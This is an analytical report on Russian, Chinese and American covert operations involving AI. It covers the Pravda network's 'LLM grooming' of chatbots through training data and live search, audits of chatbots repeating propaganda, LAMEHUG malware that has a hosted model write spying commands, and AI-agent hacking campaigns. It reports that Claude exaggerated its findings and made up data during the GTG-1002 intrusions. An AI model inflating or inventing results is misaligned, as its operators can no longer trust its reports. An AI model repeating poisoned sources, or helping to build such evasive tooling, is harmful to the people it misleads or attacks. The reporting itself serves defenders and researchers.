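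Automation also left patterns that could expose many accounts at once. Meliorator's accounts shared e-mail domains and sent X identical browser descriptions. The agency's staff had registered accounts through a range of ordinary American e-mail services, where false addresses are hard to tell from real ones. Journalists began exposing the agency in 2014, but Facebook did not disclose the Russian advertising until September 2017. That month Irina Kaverzina, a specialist at the agency, wrote to a relative that "the FBI busted our activity (not a joke)" and that she was busy covering her tracks.

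### Account networks in the 2026 midterms

The best-documented cases of Russian interference in the campaign for the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 involve AI-made videos, but also simple bots and people whom Russia appears to pay. Shortly before the elections, Gordon (2026) wrote in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* that Russia no longer needed a troll factory because most of its bots were now AI chatbots, but these cases don't show so complete a change.

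On 20 October, a new X account with few followers posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos. A network of 15 accounts, which Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots, shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then posted it in replies to politicians and journalists.

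The security company Alethea reported that one video got about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By the end of the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. The large accounts probably mattered more than the 15 bots because they already had followers. However, the published figures don't separate the views each group brought in.

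View counts can be fake. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* summarises a Bloomberg analysis of 130 videos and fake newspaper pages from Matryoshka, a Russian operation that imitates news organisations. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* describes earlier clips from the same campaign, in which celebrities appeared to denounce Democrats under a CNN logo. Views of some posts rose to as many as 200,000 in an hour and then stopped rising. One video about Senator Amy Klobuchar had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts.

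A real audience of that size would almost certainly have reacted more. The operators may have hoped that a large number would make a video look popular or get X to recommend it. They may also have wanted to impress whoever was paying them. X suspended 80% of the accounts that Bloomberg had linked to the videos, but new ones kept appearing.

The largest count of fake accounts came from Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting them. It examined about 274,000 posts from 168,000 accounts discussing six races in five states, and classified about 19,300 of the accounts as fake or coordinated. These accounts attacked candidates of both parties. According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which relays a New York Times report, Cyabra did not establish who ran them, so they cannot count as evidence of Russian activity. Cyabra's vice president, Keith Noble, said that real people were behind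 some of the false profiles.

Roughly one in nine of the posts showed signs of inauthentic activity, but real users' posts received 99.8% of views on X. Cyabra found no evidence that the fake accounts had changed votes, but its data probably could not have shown such an effect. To estimate one, Eady and colleagues needed to know what particular people saw, what they had thought beforehand and how they then voted.

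## Russian websites written to influence people and chatbots

Storm-1516 and Matryoshka, the operations behind the fake midterm videos, try to reach people. Another Russian operation, the Pravda network, republishes vast numbers of pro-Kremlin articles but seems to have very few readers, and some researchers think it is meant for chatbots. If that works, Russia can influence what American AI systems tell their users without hacking anything.

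### Who does what

The Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 invents stories and spreads them in stages. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, a supposed whistle-blower or citizen journalist first posts a video on a new channel. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes how websites padded with AI-written articles then carry the story, and influencers and fake accounts share it. Some of the accounts have posed as fan pages for Ivanka Trump and other political figures. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) mentions a fake BBC report that linked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to a stolen Cézanne, and says that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories.

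Western governments and companies attribute Storm-1516 to Russian state actors, but they name different ones. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, thinks Storm-1516's material may come from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which the US Treasury sanctioned over deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 American election. VIGINUM also names Yury Khoroshenky, a possible officer of the GRU's Unit 29155, whom others have publicly accused of financing and coordinating the operation. These accounts could all be true, since former Internet Research Agency employees could be working with GRU money.

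Matryoshka's operators post their imitation news clips and also send them to newsrooms and fact-checkers with requests to investigate. The Finnish company CheckFirst documented this in 2024 under another name, Operation Overload. The requests use up fact-checkers' time, and a published debunking may show the fake to people who would otherwise have missed it.

According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the Pravda network collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and republishes it on about 150 websites. Around 40 of these are in Russian and have names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network produces no stories or clips of its own, but it published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, which is feasible only because software can copy and translate them.

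The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the Pravda network appeared to be aimed at chatbots. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it and repeat its claims. The evidence of intent is mostly indirect. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". But VIGINUM connects Dougan with Storm-1516, a different operation, so his remark is weaker evidence of what the Pravda network's operators want.

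### What a language model added to a fake newspaper

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, belonged to the operation researchers now call Storm-1516. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) dates the site's adoption of a language model to 20 September 2023 and uses that date to compare its output before and after the change.

Until that day the site had copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. Afterwards the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One of the first new articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Stray text in other articles shows that the model also helped to choose material by scoring source stories for importance.

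The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site's daily output after the switch was 2.4 times its output in the busier part of the earlier period. They excluded the two slow months just before the switch because including them would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out other changes at the site at the same time.

Individual DC Weekly articles also began to mix more topics, by the researchers' measure. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the share of each article, p<sub>i</sub>, that belonged to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This doesn't measure how many subjects the site covered as a whole, but the site did start drawing on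 Fox News and a wider range of Russian state media, probably because a language model could translate articles and add the slant the operators wanted.

AI assistance let the operators produce more text, and in a survey experiment the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Most of these articles were probably published to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper when it ran an invented story. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one such story, that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The 2.4-fold increase is mainly an increase in filler articles.

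The operation still uses models this way and still makes careless mistakes. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from 84 of its websites and found that 50 of the sites had published text that revealed the model's role or instructions. One article, which apparently nobody read before it went online, ended with a ten-point checklist that required the model to rewrite the original in French, remove mentions of other media, condemn Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and write positively about Putin.

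The French articles probably came from open-weight models, which no company can take back from the operators. Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles, because a model tends to change AI-written text less than human writing. The results supported an earlier attribution to Meta's Llama 3 family and suggested that the operators also used models from the French company Mistral.

### From a website to a chatbot's answer

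A false claim can get into a chatbot's answer through training data or live search.

In the first case, a developer's software copies billions of web pages, and the developer removes junk and distrusted sources before training a model on the rest. If many of the remaining pages repeat a claim and few contradict it, the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Propaganda takes months to affect a model this way, and the developer can block some of it by excluding known sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open European model, describes excluding every domain that the European Union has sanctioned, including the Pravda network's.

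Filtering Pravda sites out of training data doesn't remove their claims from other sites that have repeated them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources. Most developers train on Wikipedia, so a model could still learn a Pravda claim from a Wikipedia article.

Some evidence suggests that state-controlled text affects models through training. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Euronews (2026) reports that the Policy Genome project, which asked Western, Russian and Chinese models about the war in Ukraine, also found that the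 language of a question affected the likelihood of propaganda in the answer. However, the Pravda network lacks the advantage in English that a government has when it controls most of the news in its own language.

Live search is much faster and doesn't change the model at all:

1. Someone asks about a claim, and the chatbot's software turns the question into a search query.
2. A search engine returns matching pages. If reliable outlets have ignored the claim, many of these pages may come from sites that spread it.
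3. The software adds text from the pages to the model's input.
4. The model writes an answer from this text, usually with links.

In an example NPR found, a video imitating the French magazine Le Point claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video. When the testers asked Meta AI about the claim, it attributed the story to "a report by French magazine Le Point", which had published no such report. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official source had confirmed the numbers.

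### The Social Design Agency's plans

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that works for the Kremlin, has explicitly planned to influence chatbots. Its leaked papers are therefore better evidence of intent than the volume of material the Pravda network publishes. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, a Bloomberg investigation by Baker and Bengani (2026), reviewed 73 files dated May 2023 to April 2026.

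One planning paper, "Projects 2026", describes a "self-populating knowledge base" for Germany, apparently an imitation of Wikipedia. In the Khodorkovsky blog's translation, the agency says the database "already holds over 200,000 pages" but doesn't say that it has published them. Bloomberg couldn't identify the websites because the paper doesn't name them.

The agency meant to edit only 100 articles a month, or 1,200 a year, which is 0.6% of 200,000. Presumably almost all the rest would be ordinary encyclopedia text that made the edited articles look trustworthy. The agency also planned to promote edited articles in search engines through "behavioral factors", which probably means faking the clicks and visits that make a page look popular.

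Another target was to "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles, 500 times a month. The paper doesn't explain this. An outside contractor can't retrain a company's model, so employees may have planned to paste the articles into chatbots or ask questions that led to them. At best, that might add a few conversations to a developer's later training data. Getting the pages into search results looks more practical.

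The agency had a similar project for Armenia, which held a parliamentary election on 7 June 2026. One proposal, dated 14 April, was to copy Wikipedia, add invented crimes to a leading politician's page, and host the site in Turkey to hide Russia's role. Bloomberg found three sites, registered in January, that had pages copied from Wikipedia. Their host suspended them on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won decisively. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that models may be more vulnerable in smaller languages, because companies have fewer specialists who can spot manipulative sources in those languages.

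The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers think so, and Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed. It is less clear who wrote each file. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, caution that many of the files don't name an author and could have come from the agency, Putin's presidential administration or somewhere else. In the leaked chats, an official from the administration discusses funding and waits for a superior's approval, which is good evidence that the Kremlin supervised the work.

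The view counts in the files are much less trustworthy. In one internal report, the agency claims 86 million views for a false story that Zelensky had bought his mother two flats in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. In another, it claims 10.6 million for a story that Pashinyan had bought a villa in France. The agency uses these numbers to market itself to the officials who pay it. It says its "project contractors" generated 10 million of the Burj Khalifa views and 2 million of the villa views, but no outsider has verified any of the figures. According to a leaked chat, Pashinyan had to deny the villa story. That is easier to check, but a denial doesn't show how many voters believed the story.

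Bloomberg attributes the two stories to Storm-1516. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject takes the leak as a sign that the operation coordinates with the presidential administration. That is plausible, but a contractor might also report on somebody else's success.

The plan gives the Kremlin a small reason to prefer that foreign chatbots stay online rather than be shut down, because the agency can influence people through chatbots only while people use them. This is an inference from the plan, which doesn't discuss AI policy.

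### Why the audits disagree

Several organisations have asked chatbots about known falsehoods and counted how many answers repeated them. Their results range from 5% to about a third.

Sadeghi and Blachez carried out the best-known audit in March 2025 for NewsGuard, which rates news sites. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* breaks down the results, and Riddle adds that 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda sites. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reports the lowest rate. The think tank Demos published its audit in July 2026, and Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports the findings in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. NPR and NewsGuard ran their test the same month.

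| Audit | What the testers asked about | Chatbots or models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 10 | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim; 48.2% debunked it |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Thirteen questions, including five from NewsGuard | 4 | 5% of answers supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Fifty claims from ten articles by one sanctioned organisation | 5 | 16.6% of answers served the propaganda; 52% rejected or debunked it |
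| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Fifteen false stories from Russia, China and Iran | 6 | About 75% of answers debunked the story |

Much of the difference comes from how obscure the claims were. Alyukov and colleagues repeatedly asked each of the four chatbots their questions in Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Three questions were about famous falsehoods that major news organisations had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these cited a Pravda site. The five questions from NewsGuard produced Pravda links in 14 of 160 answers. Five more, which the researchers wrote to match very specific Pravda stories, produced links in 20 of 160. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists the questions that drew these links, including whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

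When a question is that specific, a search may find only the sites that made the claim up. Researchers call a topic that reliable sources have barely covered a "data void". An auditor who tests chatbots on many such topics will find a higher failure rate than one who tests them on famous falsehoods.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. The Insider reports a test in which chatbots cited Russian state sources, or sites linked to Russian intelligence or disinformation, in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to openly manipulative ones. NPR and NewsGuard asked one neutral question and one leading question about each story, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise.

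Demos's choice of models probably raised its figure. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI says it offered only to developers and has since retired, and Mistral Small 3.2 without the safeguards of Mistral's finished product. The questions were also unusually hard. They were about claims in articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Prigozhin founded, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Reliable outlets had little reason to write about most of these claims before Demos did.

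The auditors also counted failures differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed a false claim, while NPR included muddled answers. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunking answers separately, but outsiders can't check how it sorted them without the questions and scoring rules.

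The share of chatbot answers that debunked the claim rose from 48% in NewsGuard's first audit to about 75% in its test with NPR. The questions, the chatbots and the scoring had all changed, so nobody can say how much chatbots improved between the two tests.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, topics that reliable outlets have ignored, explain the Pravda links better than grooming does. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions, and that the network translates everything in bulk without aiming at neglected topics. Their evidence counts against the idea that Russia has corrupted chatbots in general, but it doesn't rule out grooming through live search, which would work best in data voids. A network that publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day will fill some of these voids whether or not anyone planned it. The researchers acknowledge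 that a campaign could target such voids, and that their sample was small.

Lawfare similarly argues that Storm-1516's stories can reach chatbots without deliberate grooming, because copies spread so widely that they turn up in searches. In either case, publishing a reliable account of the claim helps. Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, told NPR that chatbots make more errors where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, and that fact-checks can greatly improve their answers.

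NPR and NewsGuard compared how chatbots and ordinary search engines handled false stories. Chatbots sometimes left a story wholly unchallenged, but search engines more often returned only pages that repeated it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. So a person who switched from chatbots back to a search engine wouldn't necessarily see less Russian propaganda.

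None of these audits measures how often people encounter such answers, because the testers wrote the questions themselves. Google told NPR that questions like these are rare in normal use. That seems likely, although Google has an interest in saying so and the AI companies haven't published the data needed to check it.

### Did Russian bots fall silent in October 2026?

Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex between 8 and 11 October 2026. Posts claiming that the strikes had silenced Russia's troll farms soon went viral. Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that one post by Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, drew more than four million views.

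Zelensky also said social media had become easier to breathe on. This is a rare case of a leader linking the destruction of computers to a fall in propaganda, but he leads none of the three powers and wasn't talking about AI. He had also said the strikes were retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

The claim relied heavily on a chart from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic. The chart showed "bot" activity from Yandex's network falling to 0.3%, according to Kyiv Independent's *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops*. But these bots were mainly programs that read web pages for Yandex's search engine. Cybernews' *Yandex bot traffic fell, but the troll farm story does not hold* explains that the chart doesn't measure the number of social media posts.

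Analysts who looked at social media found little change outside Ukraine. NASK, a Polish state research institute, recorded no significant fall in the activity of disinformation accounts between 30 September and 11 October, although a Polish minister had spoken of a "radical decline". VIGINUM and other researchers had already traced Storm-1516 to scattered people and sites. Bot Blocker, a group that monitors Russian disinformation, told the Kyiv Independent that the bots boosting Storm-1516's posts probably belong to a commercial seller of fake engagement. Neither the people and sites behind Storm-1516 nor such a seller would have had much reason to depend on Yandex.

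Cloudflare's own count also contradicts the claim. 24 Kanal's *На людей плювати* reports that Cloudflare saw social media traffic from Russian addresses fall by only 0.6%, and bot actions such as posts, comments and likes fall by 5.7% on one platform. The company warned that it could see only traffic that passed through its systems.

The best evidence for a real drop comes from Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body that tracked 5,201 suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram in Ukraine. TechRadar's *Russian bot activity plunged 84% after Ukraine hit Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that the accounts' messages fell from 4,032 to 660 on 8 October, after the first strike, and fell again by 42.6% after the third. They didn't fall after the second strike, which only partly disabled its target. One would expect this pattern if some of the accounts ran on Yandex's servers.

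The centre published no comparison with ordinary accounts. Banks, mobile operators and news sites across Russia had outages on 8 October, so operators in Russia may simply have lost their internet connections. The centre also has a reason to make Ukrainian strikes look effective, so its more modest findings are notable. UNN's *Strikes on Yandex data centers reduced the operation of Kremlin bot networks* reports that, by the centre's count, publication in parts of the Pravda network and two similar networks fell by about half for 12 hours, but Russian bot activity overall did not decline significantly.

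The counts suggest a short interruption that mostly affected accounts aimed at Ukrainians. By 10 October, the accounts in the Ukrainian sample were posting more than they had before the first strike. UA.News' *Russian botnets quickly resumed operations after attacks on Yandex data centers* reports that the centre suspects the operators had spare capacity or moved to other servers. Cloudflare saw harmful automated traffic, a broader category than social media bots, disappear from Yandex's cloud and return through other Russian hosting companies.

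## LAMEHUG, the Russian malware that queries a language model

DC Weekly's operators used a language model to write articles, and LAMEHUG, a spying program that was publicly disclosed in July 2025, used one to write commands for the computers it infected. Hackers who probably worked for the GRU sent the program to Ukrainian officials. The model was Chinese and ran through an American company's platform, so the case involves all three powers.

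### The emails to Ukrainian officials

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, learned of an email circulating among government bodies. The sender posed as a ministry official and used an email account that the hackers had taken over. The attachment looked like a compressed PDF but contained a program, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. The team's report, available in English as AI Incident Database's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), mentions at least two other versions, including one named as an uncensored AI image generator. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, the program posed as an image generator and led the user through the steps of making a picture while it worked in the background.

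The malware worked in five steps:

1. It held fixed descriptions, in ordinary language, of the jobs the hackers wanted done.
2. It sent these through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba had specialised for programming.
3. The model turned each description into Windows commands and sent them back.
4. The program ran the commands without checking them. They recorded details of the computer and its network, and copied Office, PDF and text files from the folders where people usually keep them.
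5. The program sent everything to the hackers, who were using legitimate servers that they had broken into.

Most document-stealing malware uses commands that a programmer wrote in advance. Antivirus software can detect them by comparing a file's contents with code from earlier attacks. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, told Infosecurity Magazine that a scan of LAMEHUG would find none of the usual malicious code. The language model wrote that code only after the program was running.

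LAMEHUG made file scanning less effective, but monitoring what programs do remained about as useful as before. The program had to contact Hugging Face, which is unusual for an office computer in most ministries. It also had to copy many documents into one folder and send them out, which looks the same whoever wrote the commands. The hackers seem to have kept working on it, since Google found newer samples with better-hidden code and a different way of contacting their servers.

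### How firm is the link to the GRU?

CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, the GRU hacking group that also exploited home routers. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement by SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, repeats that judgment and adds that Russian special services control the group. It is uncertain whether APT28 sent these emails, but much more evidence, including American indictments, connects the group to the GRU. According to Resilience Media, Britain linked APT28 to another piece of malware and sanctioned 18 Russians in the same month as the LAMEHUG report.

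Google later named APT28 as the user without giving a confidence level, and so did MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry added to MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques in April 2026. Google says it identified the malware in June 2025, before CERT-UA received its reports, so it may have evidence of its own, but it hasn't published it. MITRE's entry cites earlier reports, so it doesn't independently confirm who was responsible. The entry is more useful on what the malware did, such as listing an organisation's user accounts and groups, which would help hackers move further into a network.

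### Who could have switched it off?

Alibaba made the model but had almost no control over how the hackers used it, because it had published the parameters. None of the published analyses suggests that Alibaba or the Chinese government knew what the hackers were doing.

Hugging Face had the most direct control. A program normally identifies itself to the company's service with a token, a string of characters tied to an account, and the company can cancel a token at any time. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* notes that malware with built-in keys stops working properly if somebody revokes them. An infected computer would then get no commands from the model until the hackers supplied a new token or a new version of the program.

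It isn't clear how many tokens Hugging Face would have had to cancel. Google thinks the hackers probably used stolen ones, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company Cato Networks counted about 270. However, Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* says that analysts at another security company, Splunk, reported no built-in credentials, and that nobody has established whether the malware carried a token or registered for one while running. The analysts may have looked at different versions. In any case, Hugging Face offered free access without a credit card, so the hackers could have easily replaced cancelled tokens. Neither CERT-UA nor Google reports whether Hugging Face took any action.

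Training the model to refuse wouldn't have helped much, because a system administrator might well ask for commands that list a computer's hardware or copy a folder of documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) similarly notes that the request sent by HONESTCUE, malware that gets code from Google's Gemini model, was not malicious by itself. Hugging Face had a better chance of noticing something wrong in the account activity, for example if identical requests had begun arriving from Ukraine with tokens belonging to unrelated customers.

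The American government could have asked Hugging Face to cut the hackers off, or sought a court order as it did against the GRU's router botnets. Ukraine could block the service on official computers and ask the owners of the hacked servers to clean them. Russia could have ordered the GRU to stop. China could have pressured Alibaba, but that would have had little effect.

All of these measures would have stopped one running system. A pause in training new models would not have helped, because the hackers were using one that was already trained. In its statements on LAMEHUG, Ukraine treats the case as a Russian cyberattack with an unusual tool and doesn't call for a pause or for restrictions on models. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that such operations turn governments against AI itself.

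### If the hackers run the model themselves

The hackers could also have downloaded Qwen and run it on their own server. Hugging Face could not then have seen or blocked the infected computers' requests, and defenders would have had to fall back on the methods used against botnets. However, traffic to an obscure server would have attracted more suspicion than traffic to a well-known American company.

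If the model ran on the victim's computer, the malware would no longer need even that server to write commands, but the model's size makes this difficult. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has about 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Even compressed to half a byte each, they need 16 gigabytes, which is all the memory many office computers have. PromptLock, ransomware that Google classes as a proof of concept, runs a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI locally, according to Security Affairs. QUIETVAULT, which Google has seen in real attacks, avoids the problem by using AI tools that the victim has already installed.

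Billy Leonard of Google Threat Intelligence Group raised this loss of control in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). Google has more control over its own model and disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that prompted Gemini to rewrite its code. Google describes no such step against LAMEHUG, which didn't use a Google model.

### A first, or a crude trial?

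Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, called LAMEHUG the first known malware powered by a language model, and MITRE's entry uses similar words. Google made the narrower claim that LAMEHUG was the first such malware it had seen in live operations. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne later found MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and which they consider the earliest known example. Google's claim has held up better, because The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone ever used MalTerminal in an attack, and it might have been a demonstration or a testing tool.

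LAMEHUG was the first of its kind, but Russo called it "fairly primitive" and said his team had already built a nearly identical prototype in its laboratory. He said people had scripted all the decisions and the model handled only low-level work. The model didn't receive the results of its commands and couldn't choose what to do next, so LAMEHUG wasn't an AI agent.

The model also saved the hackers very little labour. A competent programmer could write commands to list a computer's hardware and copy its documents in a few minutes. Using the model let the hackers skip that work and perhaps avoid some antivirus scans, but it made them rely on an American company's service and on the model getting its answers right. That is a poor choice for a spying operation, but it makes sense as an experiment, and Russo thought the campaign was a pilot. It may have been an experiment on real targets that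 also stole something useful. Neither CERT-UA nor Google has published the number of infected computers or stolen documents.

More autonomous malware has since appeared. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones. It repeatedly sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the instruction it receives, such as where to tap, whereas LAMEHUG had no such loop. Google disabled the operators' assets, although they had designed PROMPTSPY to accept new access keys without being reinstalled. Google doesn't link PROMPTSPY to Russia.

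### Russian hackers and models in 2026

Most Russian use of models that researchers reported in 2026 came before an attack, when hackers were choosing targets or writing code. The Hacker News' *Google Ties Suspected Russian Actor to CANFAIL Malware Attacks on Ukrainian Orgs* (2026) describes a group, possibly connected to Russian intelligence, that Google considered less skilled and less well funded than other Russian groups. Its targets included Ukrainian military, government and energy organisations. The group used models to research targets, write deceptive emails and answer basic technical questions about what to do once inside a network. A model was probably more useful to this group than to APT28, which could already do these things.

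The group's CANFAIL malware and LONGSTREAM, a program used in other attacks on Ukraine, also contain code written by a model. Google's May report says that much of this code only makes the files look harmless. For example, LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, and the model left comments in CANFAIL marking unused blocks. Neither program needs to contact a model during an attack to disguise itself this way, so cancelling an account with the model's provider would not disable copies already in circulation.

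Google's February report found that state hackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much more ambitious operation, which the company had disrupted. Anthropic calls the operators GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with reports linking them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators used Claude at nearly every stage, against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

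LAMEHUG's model had written a few commands. GTG-20006 built workflows in which AI agents set up websites for deceptive emails, sent the emails and watched for victims. Other agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. People chose the targets and intervened mostly to adjust the workflows. Anthropic had described a similar division of labour in November 2025, when it exposed GTG-1002, a campaign it attributed to China.

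The operation seems to have produced valuable intelligence. The hackers exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which they spent several days taking apart. They broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, much as the GRU had done with home routers. They also targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials through WhatsApp.

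Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which could see how the operators used Claude but has an interest in appearing vigilant. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports the allegations without confirming them independently. Microsoft's own account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, published in July, supports that part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic also warns that its cases are unusually notable, not typical of misuse, and says only that attackers can "at least in theory" now rebuild malware faster than defenders learn to detect it.

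Other reports suggest that AI use is spreading but give little sense of scale. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) says researchers observed Russia-aligned groups using commercial AI in the first half of the year. In October, Censor.NET's *Russia has stepped up cyberattacks on Ukrainian government institutions and businesses* (2026) reported that CERT-UA had seen signs of AI in deceptive emails, fake websites and malicious code more often than in 2025. It gave no count, and such signs are easy to miss in a well-written email.

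GTG-20006 depended on an American company for its model, as LAMEHUG had depended on one for hosting. Anthropic could discover the operation and cut off its access because the work ran on Anthropic's service. That advantage may not last, because a Russian service willing to pay for the servers could run GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that did well in CAISI's hacking tests, and no American supplier could then close its account.

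## Chinese and American covert operations online

In November 2025, Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of having Claude do most of the work in a hacking campaign against companies and government agencies. Ten months later, it described the Russian operation, in which Claude also did most of the work. American prosecutors also blame China for several router botnets. The United States has run covert operations too, including one that used fake accounts to tell Filipinos not to trust a Chinese vaccine during the pandemic. These cases deserve the same scepticism as the Russian ones about whether a government was responsible and how much the AI did.

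### GTG-1002

Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign in mid-September 2025 and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group went after about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators built a program that divided the work into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude. These instances looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

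Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It says Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but this figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain whether it accounts for building the program and checking Claude's results. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did between 1% and 14% of the work in these examples, not counting the building and checking. The results needed checking because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some of its "discoveries" were public information.

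Security researchers usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other organisations can search their networks for the same intruders. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission and that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that outsiders could verify very little of the report. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out that Anthropic also didn't name the targets or explain how it had identified the group.

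Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun wasn't neutral, since Meta had published open-weight models itself, and neither was Anthropic.

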